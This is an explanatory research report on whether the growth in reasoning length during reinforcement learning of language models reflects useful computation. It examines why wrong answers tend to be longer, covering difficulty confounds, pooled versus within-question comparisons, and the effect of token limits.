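# Longer reasoning and lower accuracy in language models trained by reinforcement learning

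## The claim that longer reasoning is useful computation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few dozen tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes) to tens of thousands. Developers produce these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. As the model improves, its traces often get longer, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that the model is learning to do more useful computation.

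Several findings appear to conflict with the claim that longer reasoning is useful computation. Wrong answers usually come with longer traces than right ones, and on some tasks a model that reasons for longer gets a lower score. Whether these findings refute the claim depends on the exact claim and on the comparison behind each finding.

### What writing the steps down makes possible

Most language models are transformers, which produce each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. In one pass, a transformer can do an enormous number of operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, because a result computed in an upper layer cannot return to a lower one within that pass. The model can get around this limit by writing tokens. Each token it writes enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass, so the computation can continue from there, much as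 a person doing long multiplication works from intermediate results on paper.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's opaque serial depth as the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, that it can perform without passing through something a person could read, such as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound is $11322 + 20 \log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound for a single pass, but each token the model writes starts another pass, which can build on the earlier ones.

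*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without a trace, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. With $T$ steps of trace, such transformers can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size $T$ can solve. The paper's experiments included iterated squaring, where each squaring needs the result of the last. A trace greatly improved accuracy on this task, especially in models with few layers.

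Older experiments on ordinary language models also found that writing out intermediate steps improved accuracy. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes one from 2021, in which researchers fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to answer school arithmetic problems without the steps. Its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 20.6% with them. In another experiment, from 2022, a model evaluating polynomials scored 20.1% when it wrote down its steps and 8.8% when it answered directly.

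So a trace can literally be computation. But the theorem is about capacity, and it does not follow that training teaches a model to use that capacity, much less that the four-thousandth token of a particular trace contributes to the answer.

### Sample, check, reinforce

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples several responses to a question, and a program checks the final answer in each response but not the trace. In mathematics it compares the answer with a known solution, and in programming it runs tests. It typically awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with better scores more likely and the others less likely.

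"Better" needs a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, takes the baseline from the other responses to the same question. If a group of $G$ responses earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 out of 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so in a correct response, training reinforces both the step that solved the problem and any three paragraphs of unproductive text before it.

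### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero curve

The best-known evidence for the claim comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The team started from a base model with 671 billion parameters and skipped the usual first stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. They rewarded the model for accuracy and for following a format that put its reasoning between two tags. The model sampled 16 responses to each question.

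On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the paper's first version, or 77.9% according to the revised one. Taking a majority vote over many responses raised it to 86.7%. Over the same training steps, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

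The DeepSeek team wrote that the model "naturally learns to solve reasoning tasks with more thinking time". They described the growth in thinking time as an intrinsic development, not the result of outside adjustment, and said it let the model re-examine earlier steps and try other approaches.

Two details in the same paper complicate this account. First, at about step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum response length, and both length and accuracy jumped, so an outside adjustment did play some part. The jump in accuracy still seems to support the claim, since the model did better with more room, though part of the gain may come from responses that the old limit had cut off before they reached an answer. Second, length growth alone did not distinguish the run that worked from the runs that failed. Before the large run, the team tried the same kind of training on models with 7 billion and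 16 billion parameters. Their responses also grew longer, but they became repetitive, and AIME accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

### Why the growth looks earned

People understandably found the claim convincing. In the older form of reinforcement learning for language models, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences, and that model may score long answers higher because of their length. DeepSeek's team had to control for this bias in their own reward model for helpfulness. They also showed only the final summary, without the reasoning trace, to the language models that judged some of their benchmarks. If responses grow longer under such a reward, the obvious suspicion is that the reward favors length.

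The reward from a correctness checker doesn't depend on length, so an answer of 4 to "2 + 2" gets the same reward after ten tokens as after ten thousand. If responses still get longer during training, it seems that the longer ones must have been right more often, and that the extra tokens helped.

Comparison with models that do not reason at length also suggests that longer reasoning is useful. On competition problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711. Taking a majority vote over 16 GPT-4o responses used more tokens than R1 did but hardly improved accuracy. One long sequence apparently helps more than a similar number of tokens divided among separate short attempts, although the two models differ in much besides length. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning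 Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites work showing that reasoning models use about as many of their layers as the base models they came from, so the improvement seems to come from longer text rather than deeper computation per token.

The argument from the checker is incomplete because the update rule, which turns rewards into changes in the weights, can favour length even when the reward does not. The DeepSeek team accept that the algorithm can affect length. They note that PPO, an older algorithm, penalises divergence from a reference model at every token, which may hold response length down. By contrast, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO's formula artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the growth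 in length mainly to how training minimises its loss, and treat that growth as distinct from the gain in accuracy.

A simpler objection is that padding can persist without ever having made an answer more likely to be right. The checker neither rewards nor penalizes length, and padding that appears in correct responses shares their positive advantage.

Rewarding correct answers does not always make responses longer. Whether it does depends on the model and the training set-up. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response became shorter for two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, as they trained on programming problems with verifiable rewards. Hu and colleagues describe a common pattern in which responses first shrink and then lengthen.

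### What would make the extra tokens useful

In this report, reasoning tokens are useful computation if removing them would lower the chance of a correct final answer. This definition does not depend on how the trace reads, since a trace full of careful-sounding checks may contribute nothing.

Whether a piece of reasoning looks useful can depend on how much is removed at once. Suppose that a model works out 17 × 24 twice in one trace and gets 408 both times. Removing either calculation alone doesn't change the answer, so each looks useless, but removing both may change it. To judge the reasoning added during a training run, it therefore makes sense to remove the whole added stretch rather than single tokens.

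*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) applies a closely related measure. It compares the answers a model predicts after progressively truncated versions of its trace, and treats the trace as more causally important the more those answers change. This measure rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. On other tasks, a model could improve without its answers depending more on its trace. Causally important reasoning is useful only if it changes the answer for the better, and this measure also counts passages that lead the model from a correct answer to a wrong one.

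Given this definition, the claim about length growth consists of three claims. Suppose a model's average trace grows from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens during training.

- The strong claim is that every added token helps.
- The average claim is that the 4,000 added tokens help on balance: take them away, and accuracy over the whole range of questions falls.
- The weak claim is that some of the added tokens help on some questions.

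The strong claim is almost certainly false, and few people would defend it if pressed. The DeepSeek team reports that R1 reasons excessively on simple questions. Such evidence of waste refutes only the strong claim. Nine-tenths of a trace could be padding, and the average claim would still hold if the remaining tenth corrected enough answers. The weak claim is hard to refute, and it is compatible with a training run in which the growth did more harm than good. The average claim is the one to test when deciding whether the length growth in a run is worth having, along with the size of the benefit and the number of extra tokens used.

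### Four relations between length and accuracy

"Longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy" can describe at least four relations, which need not have the same sign. Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating them as one.

When someone is always losing things around the house, their long searches are mostly for small objects, which more often stay lost, so longer searches succeed less often. The same pattern holds for searches for the house keys alone, because a search ends when the keys turn up, so most forty-minute searches are failures. Yet a rule against searching for more than two minutes would leave more keys lost. Children raised to search patiently will find more than other children only if they spend the extra time looking in new places and not in the same drawer again.

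Harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and lower accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, which it also got wrong most often. A negative correlation between length and accuracy across questions is therefore not evidence that the extra tokens did harm.

Comparing several responses by one model to the same question holds difficulty fixed. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and still found a clear negative correlation between length and accuracy within individual problems. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across different problems, but the long responses may be long because the reasoning had already gone wrong.

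Intervention means changing the length of the reasoning and measuring the effect on accuracy. That effect can differ in sign from the correlation between length and accuracy, which also depends heavily on which traces are compared. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.252 in ordinary samples from a small reasoning model. The correlation falls to about zero among pairs of traces that follow the same plan and differ only in wordiness. The apparent harm from length disappears in this comparison, but the comparison doesn't show what a longer plan would do.

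The remaining relation between length and accuracy is across training runs, among models trained to different typical lengths. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), accuracy rises with average length up to an intermediate length, then levels off or declines. Within a single run, growth in length could therefore raise accuracy at first and lower it later.

The R1-Zero curve is closest to this last kind, since it compares successive versions of one model. But every weight may have changed between an early version and a late one. The late model may score higher because it takes sounder steps, with the added length contributing little, or because it needs the length to take those steps at all. Length and accuracy would rise in the same way under either explanation.

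## Comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers

The easiest way to test whether long reasoning helps is to sample responses from a model, grade them, and compare the lengths of the correct and incorrect ones. This requires no training or other change to the model. In nearly every published comparison, the incorrect responses are longer on average. How strong this evidence is depends on which responses are included in the averages.

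### Measuring the length gap

The length gap is the mean length of incorrect responses minus the mean length of correct ones, so a positive gap means that wrong answers run longer. Measuring it with the question held fixed takes four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each question, usually between 10 and 20, from one model with the same settings.
2. Grade them, and set aside the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, since these leave nothing to compare.
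3. For each remaining question, subtract the mean length of the correct responses from the mean length of the incorrect ones.
4. Average these differences over the questions.

In symbols, if question $q$ has correct responses $C_q$ and incorrect responses $I_q$, and response $i$ is $\ell_i$ tokens long, step 3 computes

$$g_q = \frac{1}{|I_q|}\sum_{i \in I_q} \ell_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|C_q|}\sum_{i \in C_q} \ell_i$$

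and step 4 takes the mean of $g_q$.

Many papers pool the responses to all questions and take the difference between the average lengths of the correct and incorrect ones. The invented numbers below show how this shortcut can go wrong. Each model answers each of two questions ten times.

| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A**, easy question | 8 of 2,000 tokens | 2 of 2,000 tokens | 0 |
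| **Model A**, hard question | 2 of 10,000 tokens | 8 of 10,000 tokens | 0 |
| **Model A**, pooled | mean 3,600 | mean 8,400 | 4,800 |
| **Model B**, short trick question | 2 of 1,000 tokens | 8 of 4,000 tokens | 3,000 |
| **Model B**, long routine calculation | 8 of 6,000 tokens | 2 of 9,000 tokens | 3,000 |
| **Model B**, pooled | mean 5,000 | mean 5,000 | 0 |

For model A, length does not predict correctness among answers to the same question. Pooling the two questions still produces a gap of 4,800 tokens, because most of the wrong answers come from the hard question, which also requires longer answers. For model B, wrong answers are 3,000 tokens longer on both questions, but pooling hides this difference completely because the model fails mostly on the question that requires shorter answers. Real models are usually more like model A, so pooling tends to exaggerate the gap.

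### Pooled comparisons

Fatemi and colleagues pooled the responses of four models. Two, the R1-Distill models, learned to reason at length by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. The other two, Qwen2.5-Math and Phi-4, were not trained to reason at length. Each cell gives the mean length in tokens of correct responses, then of incorrect ones, on a set of 500 competition problems (MATH-500), the 2024 AIME, and multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics (MMLU-STEM).

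| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Incorrect responses are longer than correct ones in all twelve cells. On MATH-500, the gap is about 8,000 tokens for the smaller R1-Distill model and only 338 for Qwen2.5-Math. Much of this difference arises because some models write longer responses overall, and a model that writes 500 tokens cannot have a gap of 8,000. The token counts therefore don't by themselves show that training a model to reason at length creates the gap. Proportionally, wrong answers are 3.3 times as long as right ones for both R1-Distill models, 2.1 times for Phi-4 and 1.7 times for Qwen2.5-Math.

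AUROC compares response lengths regardless of their scale. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response is shorter than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 means that length is uninformative. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used it to compare Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which keeps the weights identical. On open-ended mathematics, length separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well in both modes. The strongest separation in the study, 0.965 on one benchmark, came from a model with no reasoning training. Earlier work had found length more informative in reasoning models (0.62 to 0.79) than in base models (0.56 to 0.60). Althoubi reproduced that result on multiple-choice questions and attributes the disagreement to the answer format. A length gap alone therefore doesn't show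 that reasoning training has gone wrong.

The pattern also extends beyond mathematics. In *MolecularIQ* (2026), a test of reasoning about molecules, the ten best models wrote much more on questions they always failed than on questions they always got right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) finds that errors on questions about what characters in a story know or believe cluster among extremely long responses. This is clearest on the most complex of its three benchmarks and least clear on the simplest. *U-Space* (2026) pools three models and finds that the median incorrect trace is between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. But the lengths of correct and incorrect traces overlap a great deal, so the length of a single response is weak evidence about whether it is right.

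All of these comparisons mix questions of different difficulty. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) timed four models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 433 engineering questions in two languages. Every model took longer to give wrong answers than correct ones. But the type of question also had a large effect on time. Grok 4's median was 17.4 seconds on text-only questions and 133.6 seconds on questions with figures. The paper suggests that response time partly reflects difficulty.

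### Adjusting for difficulty

One remedy is to control for difficulty statistically. In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) gave 4,428 Olympiad-level problems to OpenAI's o1-mini and to o3-mini at medium and high reasoning effort. They fitted a logistic regression to predict correctness from the number of reasoning tokens, controlling for each problem's field and which of four difficulty tiers it was in.

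Accuracy still fell as reasoning grew longer. Each additional 1,000 tokens was associated with a drop of 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort. The comparison between o1-mini and o3-mini at medium effort is the most informative, because their reasoning lengths had almost the same distribution. At that effort, o3-mini was more accurate and its accuracy fell more slowly with length.

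Accuracy falls even less per 1,000 tokens at high effort, which Ballon and colleagues attribute mainly to longer responses. At high effort, o3-mini used more than twice as many tokens on all kinds of problems, including those it could already solve at medium effort, and gained about 4 points of accuracy. If every response doubles in length and nothing else changes, the drop per 1,000 tokens halves, from 1.96 to 0.98.

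Four tiers control for difficulty only coarsely. Two problems in the same tier can differ widely in difficulty for a particular model, and the model may write more on the harder one. The paper mentions this possibility and a rival explanation, that a longer chain has more chances to go wrong. Its regression cannot separate the two.

### Several answers to the same question

Comparing responses to the same question avoids the problem of tiers. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, took 150 mathematics problems, 30 from each of five collections, and sampled 10 responses to each from the same two R1-Distill models that Fatemi and colleagues tested. They dropped the problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, and averaged the differences in length for the rest. Incorrect responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 tokens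 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

These gaps are smaller than the pooled gaps of about 8,000 and 7,200 tokens on MATH-500, but the comparison is rough because the problem sets differ. A large gap remains even when difficulty can't explain it, so the whole pattern can't be due to harder questions taking longer.

The result extends beyond two small models. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss. They sampled 16 traces per question on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. They subtracted each question's average length and average correctness from the values for its traces, then correlated the differences. Longer traces were less often correct for most models on both sets. The relation was most consistent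 on the harder mathematics problems. It was mixed on the easier ones, where some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the correlation was not significant across all the science questions, but it was significant on the subset labeled as hard for graduates.

### The shortest, a random one, or the longest

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this correlation can help select one answer from 20 responses to the same question. It compares the accuracy of always choosing the shortest response, always choosing the longest, and choosing at random.

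The comparison covered four open models. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1-0528 were trained partly with reinforcement learning, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from R1's reasoning traces. The benchmarks were three mathematics competitions of 30 problems each (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The comparison leaves out responses whose reasoning had not finished within about 32,000 tokens, since these are often endless loops. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows.

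| Model | Mathematics: shortest | Random | Longest | GPQA-Diamond: shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

The largest difference was for Nemotron on mathematics, where the shortest response was correct 34.5 percentage points more often than the longest and used 7,083 tokens instead of 19,098.

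The evidence that the longest responses are less accurate is stronger than the evidence that the shortest are more accurate. Choosing the longest response did worse than choosing at random in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, while choosing the shortest did better than random in only 12. Choosing the shortest did worse for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on HMMT (36.7% against 38.3%), for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025 (66.7% against 72.3%), and for R1-0528 on both AIME 2024 (83.3% against 83.8%) and GPQA-Diamond. Most of these differences are tiny, since one problem in a 30-problem competition is worth 3.3 points, but the same caution applies to the gains. For R1-0528, the strongest of the four models, the improvement on mathematics comes almost entirely from HMMT, where accuracy rose from 68.2% to 83.3%, and accuracy hardly changed on the two AIME sets. It is safer to conclude that unusually long responses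 are more likely to be wrong, and that the very shortest are often, but not reliably, better than average.

Hassid and colleagues also divided the questions into three equal groups by how often each model solved them. Every model wrote more on the harder groups, up to 2.9 times as much. On mathematics, incorrect responses were longer within every group that contained any. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, however, incorrect responses were as long as correct ones or slightly shorter. R1-0528 used 17,900 tokens for both kinds of response, while QwQ-32B used 11,100 for correct responses and 10,600 for incorrect ones. They conclude that shorter thinking is preferable for both easy and hard questions, which is too strong for these hardest science questions.

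The same breakdown can be used to estimate, on real data, how much pooling adds to the length gap between correct and incorrect answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on mathematics, the gap was 8,800 tokens in the easy group, 6,400 in the middle group and 1,400 in the hard group, an average of about 5,500. Using shares of correct responses estimated from the reported averages, pooling the three groups would give a gap of about 8,500 tokens, roughly 3,000 more.

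The team also counted words that suggest a change of direction, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Correct traces contained fewer of these words, which is unsurprising because they were shorter. In most cases they also contained fewer than incorrect traces of similar length. The main exception was R1-0528 on mathematics.

### Using length to choose and to train

If short responses are more often right, there's no need to wait for the long ones. Hassid and colleagues' method, *short-m@k*, starts $k$ responses in parallel, stops them all as soon as the first $m$ have finished thinking, and takes a majority vote among those $m$, with ties going to the shortest. With $m = 1$, it matched ordinary majority voting with up to 40% fewer thinking tokens when the budget was small, but for three of the four models majority voting overtook it as the number of samples grew. With $m = 3$, it did better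 than majority voting at every budget and took up to 33% less time.

*Short-m@k* is a useful way to choose among responses, but it doesn't shorten the reasoning that leads to the chosen answer. The first response to finish may be one where the model found a good approach early. A slower response cut off at the same point might not have reached an answer. So *short-m@k* could succeed even if every token in the long responses was worth writing, given how those responses began.

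A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper comes closer to varying length directly. The researchers used QwQ-32B to generate 10 responses to each of 1,000 questions. They made one training set from the shortest response to each question, one from the longest and one from a random response. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on each set.

| Training traces | 32B: mathematics accuracy | 32B: thinking tokens | 7B: mathematics accuracy | 7B: thinking tokens |
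|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 57.9% | 16,706 | 18.0% | 23,256 |
| Random | 56.3% | 17,729 | 18.2% | 24,686 |
| Longest | 56.0% | 18,094 | 16.8% | 25,586 |

The larger model scored 1.6 points higher when trained on short traces than on random ones, and used about 6% fewer tokens. The smaller model had a similar reduction in tokens but did not improve on mathematics, although its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 39.1% to 40.3%. These results support the claim that models can train on shorter traces without losing accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that brevity itself improves reasoning. The researchers chose the shortest of 10 responses, which is more likely to be correct, so the short set probably also contained more correct solutions. And because the models were trained by imitation, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if reinforcement learning produced shorter traces.

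### A peak for a fixed question

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) looked for the point at which a response becomes too short. They sampled 10 responses to each question in two mathematics collections, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and ranked the responses to each question by length. This let them compute accuracy separately for the shortest responses, the second shortest, and so on.

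For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the fourth-shortest responses were the most accurate on GSM8K and the second-shortest were the most accurate on MATH. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which was made by training that model with further reinforcement learning, the second-shortest were the most accurate on GSM8K and the shortest were the most accurate on MATH. Accuracy therefore rose with length before it fell in three of the four cases, but the peak was always in the shorter half of the responses. In every case, the shortest response was correct on more than 60% of questions.

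Su and colleagues treat the peak as an optimal reasoning length and say that this comparison holds all other factors constant. It holds the model and the question constant, but the responses still differ in approach, early mistakes and luck, any of which could affect both length and correctness. The limit of 8,000 tokens per response may also cause part of the decline in accuracy among the longest responses. Incorrect responses to MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many of them probably reached the limit before giving an answer.

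Models generally write most on the questions they find hardest, but in three of the four cases in their data, average length was greatest on questions the model sometimes solved and lower on those it never solved. They call this underthinking. Pooling therefore does not always inflate the length gap, since some of the wrong answers come from questions on which the model stops early.

### Questions the model solves only sometimes

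He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, examined which questions account for the relation between length and accuracy. They sampled 64 responses per question on GSM8K and MATH-500 from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They standardized each response's length using the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same question, so that zero marks a typical correct length. They plotted accuracy against standardized length for three groups: hard questions, which the model solved at most 25% of the time; easy questions, which it solved more than 75% of the time; and partially solvable questions, which fell in between.

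Accuracy was strongly related to length only in the partially solvable group, where it peaked at or slightly below the typical length of a correct answer and fell on both sides. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at nearly every length, with a slight drop among the longest responses. On hard questions, it stayed low at every length. Two small Gemma 4 models and an R1-distilled Llama model produced broadly similar curves, though the pattern was less clear in some cases.

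Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because when a model solves a question 98% of the time, its accuracy can't vary much with length or anything else. Even a large length gap can matter little on such questions. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's rare wrong answers to easy problems were nearly three times as long as its right ones. The location of the peak also partly reflects the method. Rescaling by the correct responses centers them around zero, so accuracy will tend to peak near zero whenever wrong answers vary more in length. The drop in accuracy at shorter lengths is still informative, because it would not appear if wrong answers were simply longer.

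Few questions are partially solvable. Subtracting the easy and hard questions that He and colleagues report from the totals leaves 23 of the 500 MATH-500 problems for the 8-billion-parameter model, and between 2% and 7% of questions across all three models and both benchmarks. When a model solves nearly all of a benchmark, the relation between length and accuracy therefore depends on a few dozen questions. Someone evaluating a training run should count these questions before drawing strong conclusions from a gap in length between correct and incorrect answers, and should expect the set to change as the model improves.

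This does not necessarily conflict with Feng and colleagues, who found the clearest relation on harder problems. They used difficulty labels that people had assigned, and they dropped questions whose responses were all right or all wrong. A strong model may solve a competition problem half the time even if people call it very hard.

### Stronger and newer models

The gap shrinks as models improve by some measures but not by others. Ballon and colleagues found that accuracy fell less per 1,000 tokens in o3-mini at medium effort than in o1-mini, a difference that longer responses cannot explain. In Hassid and colleagues' data, the advantage of the shortest response over the longest on mathematics fell from 35.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model to 22.2 in the 32-billion one, but it was 14.4 points for QwQ-32B and 24.4 for the more accurate R1-0528. Yi and colleagues measured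 a slightly larger within-question gap in the larger of their two models.

Su and colleagues' two models allow a comparison before and after additional reinforcement learning, but only with pooled data. On MATH, the training shortened correct and incorrect responses by similar amounts, so the gap stayed at about 3,600 tokens. On GSM8K, both became longer, and the gap grew from 176 tokens to almost 1,700. Together, these results show no consistent trend with capability.

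Few direct measurements exist for models released in 2026. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which now covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports accuracy and average output length but does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Its results show that newer models can use far fewer tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.0% with an average of 7,481 tokens, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 84.5% with 28,582. When every response is shorter, the difference in tokens between correct and incorrect answers would probably shrink too, so the ratio of the two lengths, or the AUROC, is a better measure for current models. Hidden reasoning is not a serious obstacle to calculating either one, since Ballon and colleagues used only token counts, but researchers still need repeated samples of answers to the same questions.

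Du and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 at several levels of reasoning effort. Going from medium to the highest setting raised its average output from 4,692 to 13,271 tokens and its accuracy from 86% to 90%. A higher setting can therefore make a model's responses longer and more accurate overall, even if, at each setting, its longest responses to a given question are the most likely to be wrong.

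## Why wrong answers can be longer even when thinking helps

Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times. Half of its responses start with a sound approach, take 2 rounds of reasoning and are right 90% of the time. The other half start badly, take 10 rounds and are right 40% of the time.

| | Responses | Rounds each | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound start | 50 | 2 | 45 | 5 |
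| Bad start | 50 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The 65 correct responses average (45 × 2 + 20 × 10) / 65, or about 4.5 rounds. The 35 incorrect ones average (5 × 2 + 30 × 10) / 35, or about 8.9 rounds. Wrong answers are about twice as long as right ones on average, and differences in question difficulty can't explain this because every response answers the same question.

Now suppose someone makes the model answer at once whenever it starts badly, and 10% of these hurried answers are right. Bad starts then produce 5 correct answers instead of 20, and overall accuracy falls from 65% to 50%. The computation in the long responses was therefore useful. Those responses were wrong more often because the model wrote at length only after a bad start.

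The conclusion that the extra rounds help depends on the 10% figure, which can't be found by comparing finished responses. If the hurried answers were right 60% of the time, the table would be the same, but the extra rounds would be lowering accuracy, and cutting them would raise it to 75%. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the length of the reasoning and measuring the effect on accuracy.

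Real responses can split in a similar way. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) found two groups of responses when a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model attempted hard mathematics problems. Responses under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. Differences between the problems may explain some of this split. Still, cutting the long responses short would lose little accuracy because they are almost never right, whereas it could lose much more if 40% of them were right.

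### Confusion on a particular attempt

A bad start is one way a model can get confused on a particular attempt, and that confusion can make it both write more and answer wrongly. Comparing responses to the same question doesn't control for this, because the model can be confused on some attempts and not others.

Asking the model for a set amount of reasoning doesn't remove this problem either. If an experimenter asks for about 4,000 tokens, the responses that run over may be the ones in which the model got confused. It is better to compare all the responses for one requested length with all the responses for another, whatever their actual lengths. The experimenter chose the requested length before any confusion arose, so confusion can't have influenced it.

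Some evidence suggests that the length of a wrong answer depends on what went wrong. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026), which studies reasoning about images, used GPT-5.5 to sort the errors among 8,230 responses into misperception, missing knowledge and faulty reasoning. Responses that failed through misperception or missing knowledge were about as long as correct ones, while those that failed through faulty reasoning were much longer. This fits the idea that trouble during reasoning produces the extra length, although GPT-5.5 may also have been more likely to label an error as faulty reasoning when the trace was long and confused.

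Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, interrupted traces at many points, asked the model for an answer, and recorded its confidence, meaning the probability it gave to that answer. Qwen3-4B's correct responses to AIME problems averaged 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. Yet confidence separated correct from incorrect responses better at early steps than at late ones. This suggests that length alone didn't cause the errors, because the two groups should then have looked alike at first and diverged later. Part of the early difference in confidence probably arises because the problems differ and this comparison pools them, but the difference still appeared before most of the extra text.

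### Responses that reach the token limit

Responses that hit the token limit have the maximum possible length, and graders usually mark them wrong because they have no final answer. This alone can make wrong responses longer on average than right ones. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a model answered grade-school problems with a 512-token limit. It was right in 99.0% of the responses that ended naturally and 31.8% of those that the limit cut off. With a 128-token limit, nearly all of the cut-off responses lacked an answer.

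Responses can run out of tokens even when the limit is much higher. Hosseini and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens, and incorrect responses averaged more than 25,000, so many of them probably reached the limit. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems at medium reasoning effort. Depending on the input format, between 3% and 25% of responses ran out of tokens and were counted as incorrect. Excluding them would have raised accuracy on problems of intermediate size by up to 58 percentage points.

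*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) leaves responses cut off at the length limit out of its accuracy figures, but counts complete responses with unreadable answers as wrong. Excluding the cut-off responses is fairer to models that write at length, but it isn't neutral, because it discards the longest responses, some of which would have ended in a wrong answer anyway. An evaluator can raise the limit until few responses reach it, then calculate the gap with and without those that still do. Althoubi also recommends reporting the share of cut-off responses for each benchmark, since an overall average can hide the benchmarks where the limit matters.

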